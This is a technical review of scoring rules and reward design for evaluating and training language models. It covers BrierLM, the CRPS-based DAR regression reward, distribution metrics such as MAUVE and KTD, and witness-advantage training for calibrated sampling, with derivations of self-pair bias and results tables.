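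The geometric mean can fail when a generator has collapsed. If the generator always gives the same next token for a prompt, and is right 40% of the time, its Brier-1 is 2 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.2. A geometric mean has no sensible value when one of its factors is negative, so an evaluator should also look at the four scores separately. Reporting the match rate with the reference and the collision rate also helps. Shao and colleagues reported both when they studied sampling temperature, and found that lowering the temperature raised both rates.

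Exact matches quickly become rare as sequences get longer. For one small CALM model, the scores for one to four tokens, multiplied by 100, were 21.81, 6.88, 2.59 and 1.25. If the score halved with each further token, it would be about 0.00002 on the same scale at 20 tokens, and an evaluator would need millions of comparisons to see any matches.

For whole articles, the estimate is nearly always zero for a perfect generator and also zero for one that writes random letters. It can still detect complete collapse, because a generator that always writes the same wrong article scores −1. But it can't rank generators that rarely repeat themselves. A score for four tokens also doesn't test whether a long text stays coherent.

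### Training on distances between samples

CALM trains with an energy loss, which uses distances between vectors. Exact matches are no use for this training because a tiny change in a vector usually leaves the decoded text unchanged. The loss is twice the fair energy score of N vectors the model draws for each chunk of text, averaged over M draws of the correct vector. CALM can train through its samples, as AIFS-CRPS does.

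Shao and colleagues used N = 8 model samples and M = 100 target draws. Target draws take almost no compute, because the encoder represents each chunk as a known distribution over vectors. Each model sample requires another run of the part of the network that generates vectors. In short training runs, BrierLM rose from 4.37 with two model samples to 4.70 with eight, but only to 4.72 with twelve. Reducing the target draws from 100 to one lowered BrierLM to 4.50. More samples helped even though the loss is fair for any N of at least two, probably because they made the gradient less noisy.

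Another test changed the exponent on the distances in the energy score. For exponents between 0 and 2, only the true distribution optimizes the score. At exactly 2, the spread of the samples cancels out and only their average matters, and BrierLM fell to zero. Exponents from 1 to 1.75 all worked, and 1 worked best, but training failed at 0.75.

The largest CALM model, with 1.82 billion parameters, had a BrierLM of 8.53, compared with 8.98 for an ordinary model with 849 million. CALM needed 13% less computation to train and 37% less to generate each token, because it produces four tokens at once from each vector. When each vector stood for a single token, CALM scored lower than an ordinary model and needed more computation. Training with the energy loss gave a higher BrierLM than diffusion or flow matching, and the resulting model generated each vector in a single step.

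Post-training such a model is still an open problem, because CALM can't calculate the log-probabilities that reinforcement learning usually adjusts.

*Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026) applies a similar idea to ordinary language models. An encoder turns each text into numerical features, and the loss is the squared distance between the average features of the model's texts and those of real texts. If the features recorded only which output occurred, the loss would equal the Brier score plus a constant. Richer features let two texts count as similar without being identical, so the loss also works for longer texts. Estimating a squared average from samples has the same self-pair problem, so a developer has to multiply features from different samples.

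### Comparing collections of texts

Encoders can also be used to compare a collection of generated texts with a collection of real ones. MAUVE, the most widely used measure of this kind, encodes every text, sorts them into clusters and compares how the two collections are spread over the clusters. The best possible score is 1.

Jiang and colleagues propose Kernel Text Discrepancy (KTD), a form of maximum mean discrepancy. It is the average similarity between two real texts, plus the average similarity between two generated texts, minus twice the average similarity between a real text and a generated one, and the best score is zero. The sliced optimal transport distance (SOL) of Kornhardt and colleagues represents each text by the encoder's output at every token and measures how far the collection of generated texts would have to move to match the collection of real ones. Franca and Tong introduce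 Jeffreys coding divergence (JCD), which fits one compression model to real text and another to generated text, then counts the extra bits needed to compress each kind of text with the other's model.

| Measure | Reference texts | Encoder | Finite-sample bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAUVE | Yes | Yes | Not corrected; scores look better with fewer texts |
| KTD | Yes | Yes | Corrected by leaving out self-pairs |
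| SOL | Yes, about 5,000 recommended | Yes | Not corrected; above zero even for two sets of real text |
| JCD | Yes | No | Tests on held-out texts, but rare letter sequences still distort it |

All four metrics detect the collapse in diversity that generative perplexity rewards. When Jiang and colleagues copied one passage 1,024 times, MAUVE fell from 0.962 to 0.004 and KTD rose from 0.000 to 1.020. For trained models, KTD ranged from 0.017 to 0.173.

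If KTD included self-pairs, they would add (1 − k)/m to the score, where m is the number of generated texts and k is their average similarity. Like the penalty in the plug-in Brier score, this term is zero for a generator that always writes the same text. With 1,024 texts it is at most 0.001, which hardly matters, but with eight it could reach 0.125, enough to reverse many rankings. Jiang and colleagues also warn against deleting duplicates that a generator produced independently, because that would hide collapse. Copying the sample file to make it look larger is a mistake too, because each text is then compared with its own copy.

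The uncorrected bias in SOL matters less than the one in MAUVE. Two sets of real text had a SOL of 2.07 with 5,000 texts each, while trained models scored between 19 and 71, so the bias matters little unless two models have very close scores. In tests by Franca and Tong, every trained model had a higher MAUVE score with 128 texts than with 1,024, and the gap between the best and worst models on OpenWebText shrank from 0.62 to 0.36. MAUVE scores from studies with different sample sizes are therefore not comparable.

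The choice of encoder matters more than the choice of distance. Franca and Tong combined four distances with five encoders. With the encoder fixed, the distances gave nearly identical rankings (correlations of at least 0.92), but changing the encoder moved one model, ELF-M, from second place to ninth. The encoder can also miss errors. When Kornhardt and colleagues replaced tokens near the beginning of each text with random ones, MAUVE, which used only the encoder's output at the last token, did not detect the change.

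JCD doesn't use the encoder, but it uses at most two and a half characters of preceding context in ordinary English text, so it mainly tests spelling and common letter sequences. It usefully separates two kinds of error, unrealistic text and missing variety. For ELF-M, compressing generated text with the model of real text took 0.05 extra bits per byte, while compressing real text with the model of generated text took 0.18. ELF-M's texts were therefore realistic at this scale but covered too little of the variety in real text.

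None of these measures is good at finding rare failures. If a generator writes real-looking text 99% of the time and something terrible the other 1%, its expected KTD is at most 0.0002, because KTD is proportional to the square of the share of bad texts. A failure that occurs once in a thousand texts has a 60% chance of not appearing in 512 samples.

These comparisons also pool texts from a whole corpus, so a model could match the corpus overall and still give nearly the same answer every time to any particular prompt, as long as different prompts get different answers. Detecting this requires several samples per prompt but only one reference answer. KTD's term for the average similarity between real answers is the same for every generator, so an evaluator can leave it out. The remaining terms compare each sample with the reference and the samples with one another. BrierLM makes the same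 comparisons using exact matches.

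## Predicting numbers with a CRPS reward

Developers can ask a language model to predict a number, such as how long a program will take to run, and sample several answers to see how much they vary. Reinforcement learning usually rewards each answer separately, for example with the negative of its squared error. The expected reward is then highest when the model always answers with the average of the outcomes it considers possible, so its samples no longer show how uncertain the outcome is. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the CRPS to reward the whole set of answers. Its method, Distribution-Aware Reward (DAR), improved accuracy and calibration, but it uses the plug-in version of the score, which favours too little spread.

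### From one score to twelve credits

For each input, the model writes K = 12 numbers, p₁ to p_K, in separate rollouts. The set's reward is minus its CRPS, so higher is better:

S = −(1/K) Σ_k |p_k − y| + (1/(2K²)) Σ_k Σ_l |p_k − p_l|

The double sum includes each number paired with itself, so this is the plug-in CRPS. Group centring would cancel S if every rollout received it. In a ten-step trial of such a shared reward, Arabi and colleagues measured a gradient of zero at every step. Park and colleagues therefore use credit by removal, which is the change in the set's reward when one rollout is left out:

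credit_k = S − S₋ₖ

where S₋ₖ is the reward of the other 11 rollouts. The idea has older relatives. *Variational inference for Monte Carlo objectives* (2016) also built a separate learning signal for each sample by leaving it out of its set.

Park and colleagues illustrate the credit with a target of 5 and three predictions, 3, 4 and 8. A squared-error reward gives them −4, −1 and −9, so it discourages the 8 most. The CRPS of the full set is 0.89. Removing the 3 raises it to 1, and removing either the 4 or the 8 raises it to 1.25, so the credits for 3, 4 and 8 are 0.11, 0.36 and 0.36. The 8 gets more credit than the 3, despite its larger error, because it is the only prediction above the target.

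A simpler method would reward each rollout with half its average distance to the other rollouts, minus its own error. These rewards average to the fair CRPS (with its sign reversed), but each rollout gets only half the credit for the distances it creates, and group centring removes a little more. A formula in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) implies that with 12 rollouts the update would contain only 45% of the proper credit for spread. For normal distributions, the best spread under this reward would then be 34% of the true spread. Credit by removal avoids this large error, and calculating the rewards took only 0.08 seconds of a 208-second training step.

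### Accuracy and calibration

Park and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to predict the running time of GPU programs (the KBSS data), the peak memory use of Python programs (APPS) and three properties of molecules. The model wrote its answer without reasoning first. In testing, they averaged 32 samples for each prediction.

| Task and measure | Supervised fine-tuning | Squared-error reward | DAR |
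|---|---|---|---|
| KBSS running time, rank correlation | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| APPS memory, rank correlation | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Solubility (ESOL), root-mean-square error | 0.881 | 0.878 | 0.871 |
| Hydration energy (FreeSolv), root-mean-square error | 2.755 | 2.561 | 2.360 |
| Lipophilicity, root-mean-square error | 0.820 | 0.822 | 0.776 |

DAR's lead over the best language-model baseline was statistically significant on every task except solubility. A specialized model that uses the three-dimensional structure of molecules was more accurate than DAR on all three molecular tasks.

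Rewarding spread improves the average prediction, Park and colleagues suggest, because errors partly cancel when predictions fall on both sides of the target. Adding a variance or entropy bonus to the squared-error reward didn't match DAR on any task, so rewarding variety without regard to the target is not enough. The exact method of assigning credit seems to matter less. A version that kept the CRPS but replaced credit by removal with a group-mean method reached 0.62 on running time and 0.781 on lipophilicity, achieving most of DAR's improvement on lipophilicity.

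To assess calibration, Park and colleagues measured how often the target fell inside a 90% prediction interval. Across the five datasets, coverage differed from 90% by an average of 3 percentage points for DAR, 15 for supervised fine-tuning and 42 for the squared-error reward. But they measured coverage after applying a further variance recalibration to all three methods. If a model's spread is always 16% too narrow, its nominal 90% intervals contain about 83% of normally distributed outcomes, and multiplying every spread by 1.19 restores 90% coverage. The coverage result therefore suggests that DAR's spread varies sensibly from one input to another, but it can't show whether the original spread was the right size.

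The uncorrected samples were in fact far too narrow:

| Task | Standard deviation, supervised | Standard deviation, squared error | Standard deviation, DAR | Error of DAR's averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KBSS, milliseconds | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.011 (mean absolute) |
| APPS, bytes | 2,070 | 0.002 | 303 | 29,100 (mean absolute) |
| ESOL | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.255 | 0.871 (root mean square) |
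| FreeSolv | 0.317 | 0.179 | 0.311 | 2.360 (root mean square) |
| Lipophilicity | 0.219 | 0.056 | 0.128 | 0.776 (root mean square) |

On the molecular tasks, DAR's errors were three to eight times its standard deviation, though the two should roughly match. A few very large errors can inflate such ratios, but hardly by that much. DAR's samples varied more than the squared-error model's on every task, but less than the supervised model's on four of the five. On KBSS, the supervised model had the better CRPS (0.307 against 0.339), which Park and colleagues attribute to a few difficult cases where DAR's predictions were too concentrated. Without the worst 2% of cases, DAR scored slightly better.

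During training on KBSS, the target also fell between the lowest and highest of the 12 predictions more often with DAR (53.6% of cases) than with the squared-error reward (37.7%). If the predictions and the target came from the same distribution, this would happen in 11 of 13 cases, or 85%.

### The spread that the reward favours

Some of this narrowness may come from the plug-in formula. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the formula underestimates the spread term by a factor of (K − 1)/K, and they call the resulting objective "slightly conservative". They also show that credit by removal adds no further bias to the gradient. The following derivation, which is not from their paper, extends their analysis to the preferred spread and to group centring.

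A policy-gradient update raises the log-probability of each rollout in proportion to its credit. Any part of the credit that doesn't depend on the rollout itself has no effect on the average update, because it pushes equally on every output the model might have written, and the probabilities must still sum to one. S₋ₖ is such a part, since it uses only the other 11 rollouts. It acts as a baseline, which can reduce noise. Only S affects the average update, which therefore follows the gradient of the expected 12-sample plug-in score. For normal distributions, the best spread under that score is 85% of the true spread.

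GRPO then subtracts the group's mean credit. S is the same for all 12 rollouts, so it cancels, leaving

A_k = (average of S₋₁, …, S₋ₖ, …, S₋₁₂) − S₋ₖ

The last term again has no average effect. The update therefore follows the average of 12 scores, each calculated from 11 rollouts, and their expected value is the 11-sample plug-in score. The preferred spread falls slightly, to 84%. Centring thus costs exactly one sample, which matters more in smaller groups:

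| Rollouts per input | Preferred ÷ true spread before centring | Preferred ÷ true spread after centring |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| 12 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 24 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

These ratios apply when the model can't determine the outcome. If the target follows exactly from the input and the model can learn the rule, the best spread is zero under both the plug-in and the fair score.

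The formula alone can't explain the narrow samples. With a correct centre and 84% of the correct spread, the range of 12 predictions would still contain a normally distributed target in about 78% of cases, compared with the observed 53.6%. Repeated training on the same examples is probably another cause. Park and colleagues trained for up to 300 steps with 256 inputs each on about 6,000 code examples, so the model may have seen each example about 13 times, always with the same target. As the model memorises those targets, even a perfect scoring formula would reward less and less spread on them, and the model may carry this confidence over to new inputs.

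### Removing the bias

Leaving out the self-pairs removes the bias, because rollouts in a GRPO group are independent given the input, unlike the ensemble members in the post-processing methods that Roberts studied. The expected fair CRPS is the same for 11 rollouts as for 12, so the expected update follows it both before and after centring.

In fact, centring has no effect on the fair credits at all. Every pair of rollouts appears equally often among the 12 reduced sets, so the average fair score of those sets equals the fair score of the full set, and the credits already sum to zero. Working out the algebra gives

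fair credit_k = (1/(K − 1)) × [(ā − a_k) + (D_k − D̄)/(K − 2)]

Here a_k is the distance from prediction k to the target, D_k is the sum of its distances to the other predictions, and ā and D̄ are the group averages. The centred plug-in credit is the same except that it divides D_k − D̄ by K − 1. With 12 rollouts, the corrected credit divides by 10 instead of 11, which makes the spread part of each credit 10% larger.

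In the example with a target of 5, the group has only three rollouts, so the correction doubles the spread part:

| Prediction | Plug-in credit | Plug-in credit after centring | Fair credit, before and after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.11 | −0.17 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.08 | −0.33 |
| 8 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.67 |

The plug-in formula gives the 4 and the 8 equal credit. Under the fair formula, only the 8 earns positive credit, because without it both remaining predictions lie below the target. Removing either of the other predictions leaves one on each side of the target, and the fair CRPS of such a pair is zero, a perfect score. The fair formula requires at least three rollouts per group, because removing one from a pair leaves a single rollout, for which the score isn't defined.

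Gao and colleagues prove more generally that crediting each rollout with the change it causes in the group's mean reward gives the correct expected gradient if the reward treats the other members of the group alike. This result covers the fair credits. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead centres removal credits with the leave-two-out method, which Takashiro and colleagues use for pass@k. Applied to DAR, this method would still optimise the 12-sample score but would not remove that score's bias.

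Developers who can differentiate through their samples have already adopted the fair CRPS. *Uncertainty-aware Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials via Learned Functional Perturbations* (2026) uses it to train a model of molecular energies and forces. *Reinforcement-Aligned Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Discrete Tokens* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it with only two forecasts at a time. Its weather model picks tokens from a list, as a language model does, so Li, Chen and colleagues approximate the derivative by treating each choice as a smooth mixture of tokens. They keep GRPO for rewards that have no useful derivative, such as whether a forecast predicted a heatwave.

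### What the derivation leaves out

The argument describes the plain policy-gradient update, but Park and colleagues used standard GRPO, which has three further parts.

Clipping, which limits how far one batch can change the probability of an output, probably matters least. Gao and colleagues prove that clipping doesn't change where training settles if the steps are small. In their simulations, reusing each batch up to eight times shifted the final probabilities by at most 0.074 in total.

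The penalty for diverging from the starting model pulls the spread of the predictions towards its value before reinforcement learning, which could be too wide or too narrow. Park and colleagues gave this penalty a small weight of 0.001.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's credits could matter more than the plug-in formula. *ViRA* (2026) notes that this division biases the gradient even for ordinary rewards. With a CRPS reward, the bias should be towards less spread. Credits are small and favour less spread when the target falls near the middle of the predictions, but are large and favour more spread when it falls far outside them. The division makes both kinds of group count about equally, so the rare large signals for more spread lose much of their weight.

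A rough calculation, also not from the paper, gives the size of the effect. For normal distributions and a very large group, where the plug-in bias disappears, the pushes to widen and narrow the model's spread cancel out when it is about 65% of the true spread. The figure for 12 rollouts will differ somewhat, but the fair formula wouldn't prevent this kind of narrowing. Park and colleagues present the division as an advantage because it lets them use the same settings for targets measured in milliseconds and in bytes. Developers could get the same benefit without changing the balance between groups by dividing all rewards in a dataset by one fixed number, such as the standard deviation of the training targets.

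### Noise and stray predictions

An unbiased credit can still be a poor choice if it is much noisier. For normal distributions with the correct spread, the mean squared centred credit is 48% larger under the fair formula than under the plug-in formula with three rollouts, 18% larger with four, and only 1% larger with twelve. Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern for a diversity reward. With three rollouts, their unbiased credit had 5.3 times the variance of a standard leave-one-out method, which was biased, and with four it had 1.7 times the variance. Noise is therefore no reason to keep the plug-in formula at the group size Park and colleagues used.

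Stray predictions are a more serious concern. If all the other predictions equal the target, the fair CRPS doesn't penalize a single stray value, and all the fair credits are zero. The plug-in formula does penalize it, with a centred credit of −δ/132 if there are 12 rollouts and the stray value is wrong by δ. A language model can easily write an extra digit, so stray values may be more common than in weather forecasting. A developer who wants some protection in every update could use the almost fair CRPS from AIFS-CRPS.

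### An experiment to test the correction

Park and colleagues varied the number of rollouts from 4 to 24. On KBSS, the rank correlation rose from 0.59 with 4 rollouts to 0.65 with 8 and 0.66 with 12 or more. They reported no spreads for these runs, so the results can't show whether larger groups reduced the plug-in bias or just the noise.

A cleaner test would use an artificial task with a known distribution. Park and colleagues have one, in which each target comes from a mixture of two normal distributions that depends on the input. They trained on 1,200 fixed examples, but drawing a new target each time would prevent the model from memorizing the answers. Replacing the mixture with a single normal distribution would allow a direct comparison with the ratios above.

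The experiment needs to train with the plug-in credit and with the fair credit, each with and without division by the group's standard deviation. Without the division, the plug-in credit should produce about 53% of the true spread with four rollouts and 84% with twelve, while the fair credit should produce 100% with both. Four rollouts give the stronger test, because other flaws in training could easily hide the 16% difference expected with twelve. With the division, both credits should produce narrower samples, if the rough calculation is right.

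The researchers would have to measure the spread before any recalibration, using many samples per input. They should also compare the models by fair CRPS, since plug-in CRPS with 32 test samples would still favour a model with 94% of the true spread. On real data, where the true distribution is unknown, they can instead measure the ratio of spread to error on new inputs. DAR's samples were so narrow on real data that the correction would probably close only a small part of the gap.

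## Teaching a model to sample from a stated distribution

A model's sampling error is easy to measure when the prompt states the distribution, and it can be large. Arabi and colleagues told Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, that a biased coin lands on heads with probability 0.005, and asked for the result of one flip. The model gave heads a probability of 0.678. After about one GPU-hour of reinforcement learning on similar prompts, that probability fell to 0.041, still about eight times the stated value.

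In separate tests, the untrained model correctly identified the distribution and its parameters from the prompt for at least 90% of the targets in five of six families. Changing the temperature can't correct the model's error on the coin, because it changes the gap between the two probabilities but not which one is larger.

Larger models have the same problem. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked three Gemini models, in 1,024 separate calls, to pick one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability. If the picks were uniform, an attacker who always chose the least inspected server would succeed 75% of the time. Against the models' actual picks, the attacker would succeed 96.6% to 99.9% of the time.

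### A reward for each rollout

Arabi and colleagues start from the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far apart two distributions are. It takes the average of a test function under each distribution and looks for the function, among all those up to a fixed size, that makes the two averages differ most. For a finite list of outcomes that either match or don't, the squared MMD is

Σ_x (π(x) − q(x))²

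where π(x) is the model's probability of outcome x and q(x) is the target probability. This is also the amount by which the model's expected Brier score, summed over categories, exceeds the best possible score when outcomes follow q. The test function with the largest difference is called the witness function. Here it is proportional to π(x) − q(x), so it is positive for outcomes that the model produces too often and negative for those it produces too rarely.

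A small increase in π(x) changes the squared MMD by 2(π(x) − q(x)) times the increase. To reduce the squared MMD, training should therefore reward each outcome with 2(q(x) − π(x)). The program can't see π(x), but it can estimate it from the other rollouts in the group. If f₋ᵢ(x) is the share of the other G − 1 rollouts with outcome x, rollout i gets the witness advantage

A_i = 2(q(x_i) − f₋ᵢ(x_i))

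The other rollouts are independent draws from the model, so this share equals π(x_i) on average. Before GRPO subtracts the group mean, the expected update is exactly the negative gradient of the squared MMD for any group of two or more rollouts.

Suppose the target gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a group of five rollouts comes out as A, A, A, B, C:

| Outcome | Target | Share of the other four | Witness advantage | After centring | After centring, if each rollout also counts itself |
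|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (three rollouts) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.12 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

Training makes A less likely and the other two more likely. The last column has the same signs but weaker pushes.

### Two pushes towards fewer outcomes

If a rollout counts itself, the share of its outcome becomes

1/G + ((G − 1)/G) × f₋ᵢ(x_i)

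The added 1/G is the same whatever the rollout answered, so it does not affect the average update. The factor (G − 1)/G shrinks the penalty for repeating an answer but not the reward for matching the target, which adds a push, with weight 1/G, towards a higher collision probability. This is the self-pair error of the plug-in Brier score in another form.

Leaving the rollout out removes this push, but centring brings one back. The group mean contains the other rollouts' rewards, which depend on what this rollout answered. If the B rollout in the example had answered A, the reward of each existing A rollout would have fallen from 0 to −0.5. That would have lowered the group mean and so raised the advantage of the rollout that switched. Centring therefore refunds part of the penalty for repetition. Arabi and colleagues prove that the expected update after centring is

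−((G − 1)/G) × gradient of squared MMD + (1/G) × gradient of collision probability

Counting the rollout itself as well would raise the second weight from 1/G to 2(G − 1)/G², nearly twice as much.

They also work out where the centred update leads. With K possible outcomes, each target probability q(x) moves to

q(x) + (q(x) − 1/K)/(G − 2)

as long as none of these values is negative. This is the formula for the plug-in Brier score's optimum with G − 1 samples. With 64 rollouts, a centred witness advantage therefore favours the same distribution as a plug-in Brier score computed from 63 samples. If rollouts also counted themselves, it would favour the same one as a plug-in score from only 32.

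The total variation distance between this optimum and the target is at most 1/(G − 2), or 0.016 for 64 rollouts. This error is small overall, but it can remove a rare outcome entirely. For a coin, the formula gives heads zero probability whenever its target probability is below 1/(2(G − 1)), which is 0.008 for 64 rollouts. In the opening example, a model that never answers heads would therefore score best on the centred objective. Training stopped at 0.041, long before this mattered.

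With only two rollouts per group, the shares cancel and each advantage is the difference between the two target probabilities. The best policy is then to always give the most likely outcome. Gao and colleagues showed this with a 9-billion-parameter model on GlobalOpinionQA, which records how people in different countries answered opinion questions. Training with GRPO and two samples per question raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49. Team-GRPO, their unbiased method of crediting rollouts, lowered it to 0.08. For groups of three or more, their results imply that multiplying f₋ᵢ by (G − 1)/(G − 2) exactly removes the centring bias from the witness advantage. With 64 rollouts, this raises the penalty for repetition by only 1.6%.

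### Simpler rewards

A simpler method would be to measure the total variation distance between the group's frequencies and the target and give every rollout the same score, but centring would again make every advantage zero. Arabi and colleagues tried to fix this by drawing 256 rollouts for one prompt, splitting them into four subgroups of 64 and comparing the subgroups' scores.

The repaired reward produces a signal, but training on it minimizes the expected distance between 64 draws and the target distribution, not the distance between the model's own distribution and the target. Suppose one outcome has probability 0.9 and 64 rare ones share the remaining 0.1. A perfect sampler's 64 draws have an expected distance of 0.106 from the target, because chance makes some rare outcomes too frequent and leaves others out. A model that always gives the common outcome has a distance of exactly 0.1,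 so it scores better. Total variation isn't a polynomial in the model's probabilities, so it has no unbiased estimate from a finite number of samples.

The repaired signal is also coarse, with at most four different advantages among 256 rollouts. After 600 training steps, the median distance on the training targets was 0.55, where it had started. (This figure excludes Zipf distributions, in which a few outcomes are common and a long tail of others is rare.)

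Another option is to keep a separate reward for each rollout but use only its sign, +1 for an outcome that is too rare among the other rollouts and −1 for one that is too frequent. This fails for rare outcomes. With 64 rollouts, the share among the other 63 is either zero or at least 1/63, about 0.016. If the target probability is lower than that, the sign shows only whether another rollout gave the same answer. The expected reward is

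2(1 − π(x))^(G − 1) − 1

which doesn't contain q(x) at all. Before centring, it stays positive until the model gives the outcome a probability of 0.011, even if the target is 0.001. Any rare outcomes that the model keeps end up with the same probability as one another.

The training results confirmed this. On the Zipf targets, the median distance ended at 0.60 with the sign reward and 0.10 with the witness advantage. On the other training targets, the two were close, at 0.151 and 0.132 respectively.

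### Measuring the improvement

Even a perfect sampler's frequencies differ from the target after a finite number of draws. With 500 draws, the total variation distance averages 0.018 for a fair coin and about 0.17 for a uniform choice among 100 outcomes. Arabi and colleagues therefore report excess total variation, which is the measured distance minus the average distance of a perfect sampler with the same number of draws. They estimate that average by simulation. A perfect sampler has an average excess of zero on every target, so results on simple and complicated targets can be compared.

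Subtracting the same amount from every model's score on a target doesn't make the scoring fair, because it can't change which model scores better there. If a target has many outcomes too rare to show up reliably in 500 draws, a model that never produces them can still score better than a perfect sampler.

The main run used 80 training targets, 16 from each of five families: biased coins and the binomial, geometric, Poisson and Zipf distributions. It ran for 600 steps, each using four prompts with 64 rollouts per prompt. The test on unseen families used 100 targets from five families, such as the highest roll of several dice, and these prompts listed the valid outcomes. The supervised baseline trained directly on the probabilities of the 80 training targets.

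| Measure | Untrained | Supervised training | Witness advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess error, training targets (without Zipf) | 0.477 | 0.053 | 0.101 |
| Excess error, same families, new parameters (without Zipf) | 0.483 | 0.094 | 0.161 |
| Excess error, unseen families | 0.589 | 0.406 | 0.376 |
| MMLU (general knowledge), accuracy | 58.4% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| IFEval (following instructions), accuracy | 51.2% | 28.1% | 52.8% |

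Supervised training matched familiar distributions better, while the witness advantage did slightly better on unseen families and preserved the model's general abilities. Without training, choosing the best temperature for each target with knowledge of the answer reduced the error on unseen families only to 0.478.

The comparison of general abilities shows that the witness advantage can preserve them, but not that supervised training must damage them. The supervised run had no penalty for moving away from the original model and used a learning rate five times as high. Arabi and colleagues say they did not tune this run to preserve abilities, and they note that earlier researchers had used a gentler version of the method with little loss on a test of conversation.

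Some of the average improvement on unseen families can come from a general change in which numbers a model outputs, without the model following the prompt any better. In a further test, training on a single geometric distribution reduced the error on unseen families by 33%, compared with 24% for training on five families with prompts in the same format. But the single-target model got worse on two of the five unseen families, and it ignored the stated parameter when tested on other geometric distributions. The five-family model improved on every unseen family, which is better evidence of a general skill.

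Group size had little effect. With groups of 8 to 128 rollouts and the same total number of rollouts per step, the witness advantage reduced the error on unseen families by 32% to 40%. The bound on the centring bias is 0.17 for groups of eight, but other errors evidently mattered more. The repaired group score, which had failed on the training targets, still reduced the error on unseen families by 25% to 31%, and its confidence intervals overlapped those of the witness advantage.

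Much of the remaining error came from draws that varied too much. On the binomial and Poisson training targets with the largest errors, the standard deviation of the model's draws was typically 7 to 15 times that of the target, both before and after training. A run that rewarded only variety, using an entropy bonus and no target, raised the error on the training distributions from 0.477 to 0.663.

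### Opinions and urns

Arabi and colleagues then trained the same model on 1,600 prompts that stated either the colours in an urn or the shares of people in a country who gave each answer to an opinion question. They tested it on new urns and questions, and on a task about the book preferences of demographic groups that was not part of the training. They also removed the stated probabilities from the urn and opinion prompts, so that the model had to work them out from the balls in the urn or from what it knew about the country. These are the median excess errors:

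| Task | Untrained 1.5B model | Untrained Llama-3.1-8B | Trained 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urn draws | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| GlobalOpinionQA | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Book preferences | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Urns and opinions, probabilities removed | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

Training took about 2.5 GPU-hours and lowered MMLU accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, more than chance would explain. The change in IFEval score was within the margin of error. The results without stated probabilities are probably the most useful, because software can sample from a stated distribution without a language model.

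### Other ways to reach a target distribution

Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, that a random number generator is exact and uses less compute when the distribution is written down. Gu and colleagues found that the strongest models can turn a random number in the prompt into a correct draw, but this fails for complicated distributions.

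Software can also draw samples from a distribution that the model describes. On 100 American survey questions, Jang and colleagues found that gpt-4o's description of the answer distribution had a total variation distance of 0.22 from the real one, compared with 0.46 when the answers of 100 simulated respondents were pooled. How well this works depends on the model. When Arabi and colleagues asked their small model to list outcomes with probabilities, the readable lists had a median distance of 0.71 from the target.

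The witness advantage has only been tried on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Baldelli and colleagues tested larger models too, but with supervised training instead, on 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. One version of their method trains on the correct probabilities for each next token, and the other trains on answers drawn from the target distribution. Both typically reduced the error on 12 unseen distribution families by a factor of two to four, but the second needed about ten times as many updates. The training adjusted only a small set of added parameters. A combined score for general ability over five benchmarks fell for most models but rose for some of the larger ones, and arithmetic declined most consistently. Supervised training therefore doesn't have to harm general ability as much as it did in Arabi and colleagues' baseline.

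The witness advantage also needs a known probability for every outcome in a finite list. In principle, a single reference answer y drawn from the target could replace the known probability. The reward would be

2(1{x_i = y} − f₋ᵢ(x_i))

where the first term is 1 if the rollout matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Its average is q(x_i), so the expected update stays the same. (This step is not from the paper.) The signal would be noisier, and as with DAR, the model could memorize any reference that training reused. For free text, exact matches would be too rare, so Arabi and colleagues suggest measuring similarity between responses instead, but they haven't tested this.

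Supervised fine-tuning on samples doesn't need known probabilities either. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the model's collision probability differs from the target's by at most the square root of the excess loss, which is the model's average logarithmic loss minus the lowest possible value. If the excess loss is 0.01, the two collision probabilities differ by at most 0.1. With limited data, the model's collision probability can be higher or lower than the target's, so supervised training has no built-in bias toward too little variety.

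Reinforcement learning favors the answers with the highest reward unless the reward depends on how often the model already gives each answer. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) rewards each response with the logarithm of its answer's probability under an estimated target distribution. If the target were fixed and the objective had no other terms, the best policy would always give the answer that is most likely under that target.

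Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, do include the model's own frequencies in the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B to answer survey questions as a person with a given age, party, religion and so on. For questions whose options have no natural order, a rollout's reward is the share of people in one of that person's demographic groups who gave the same answer, minus a running average of the share of the model's rollouts that gave it. The running average includes the rollout being judged, but the latest batch has a weight of only 0.2. After the first batch for a question and group, each rollout therefore counts for at most 0.025 of the average, compared with 0.125 if the average covered only the current eight rollouts.

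A larger distortion comes from a second reward, which gives one point for matching the respondent's actual answer. On its own, this reward favours always giving the most common answer. If people split 60 to 40 and nothing in the prompt shows who will answer what, a calculation (not from the paper) suggests that the two rewards together favour a split of 70 to 30, because only at that split do both answers earn the same expected reward.

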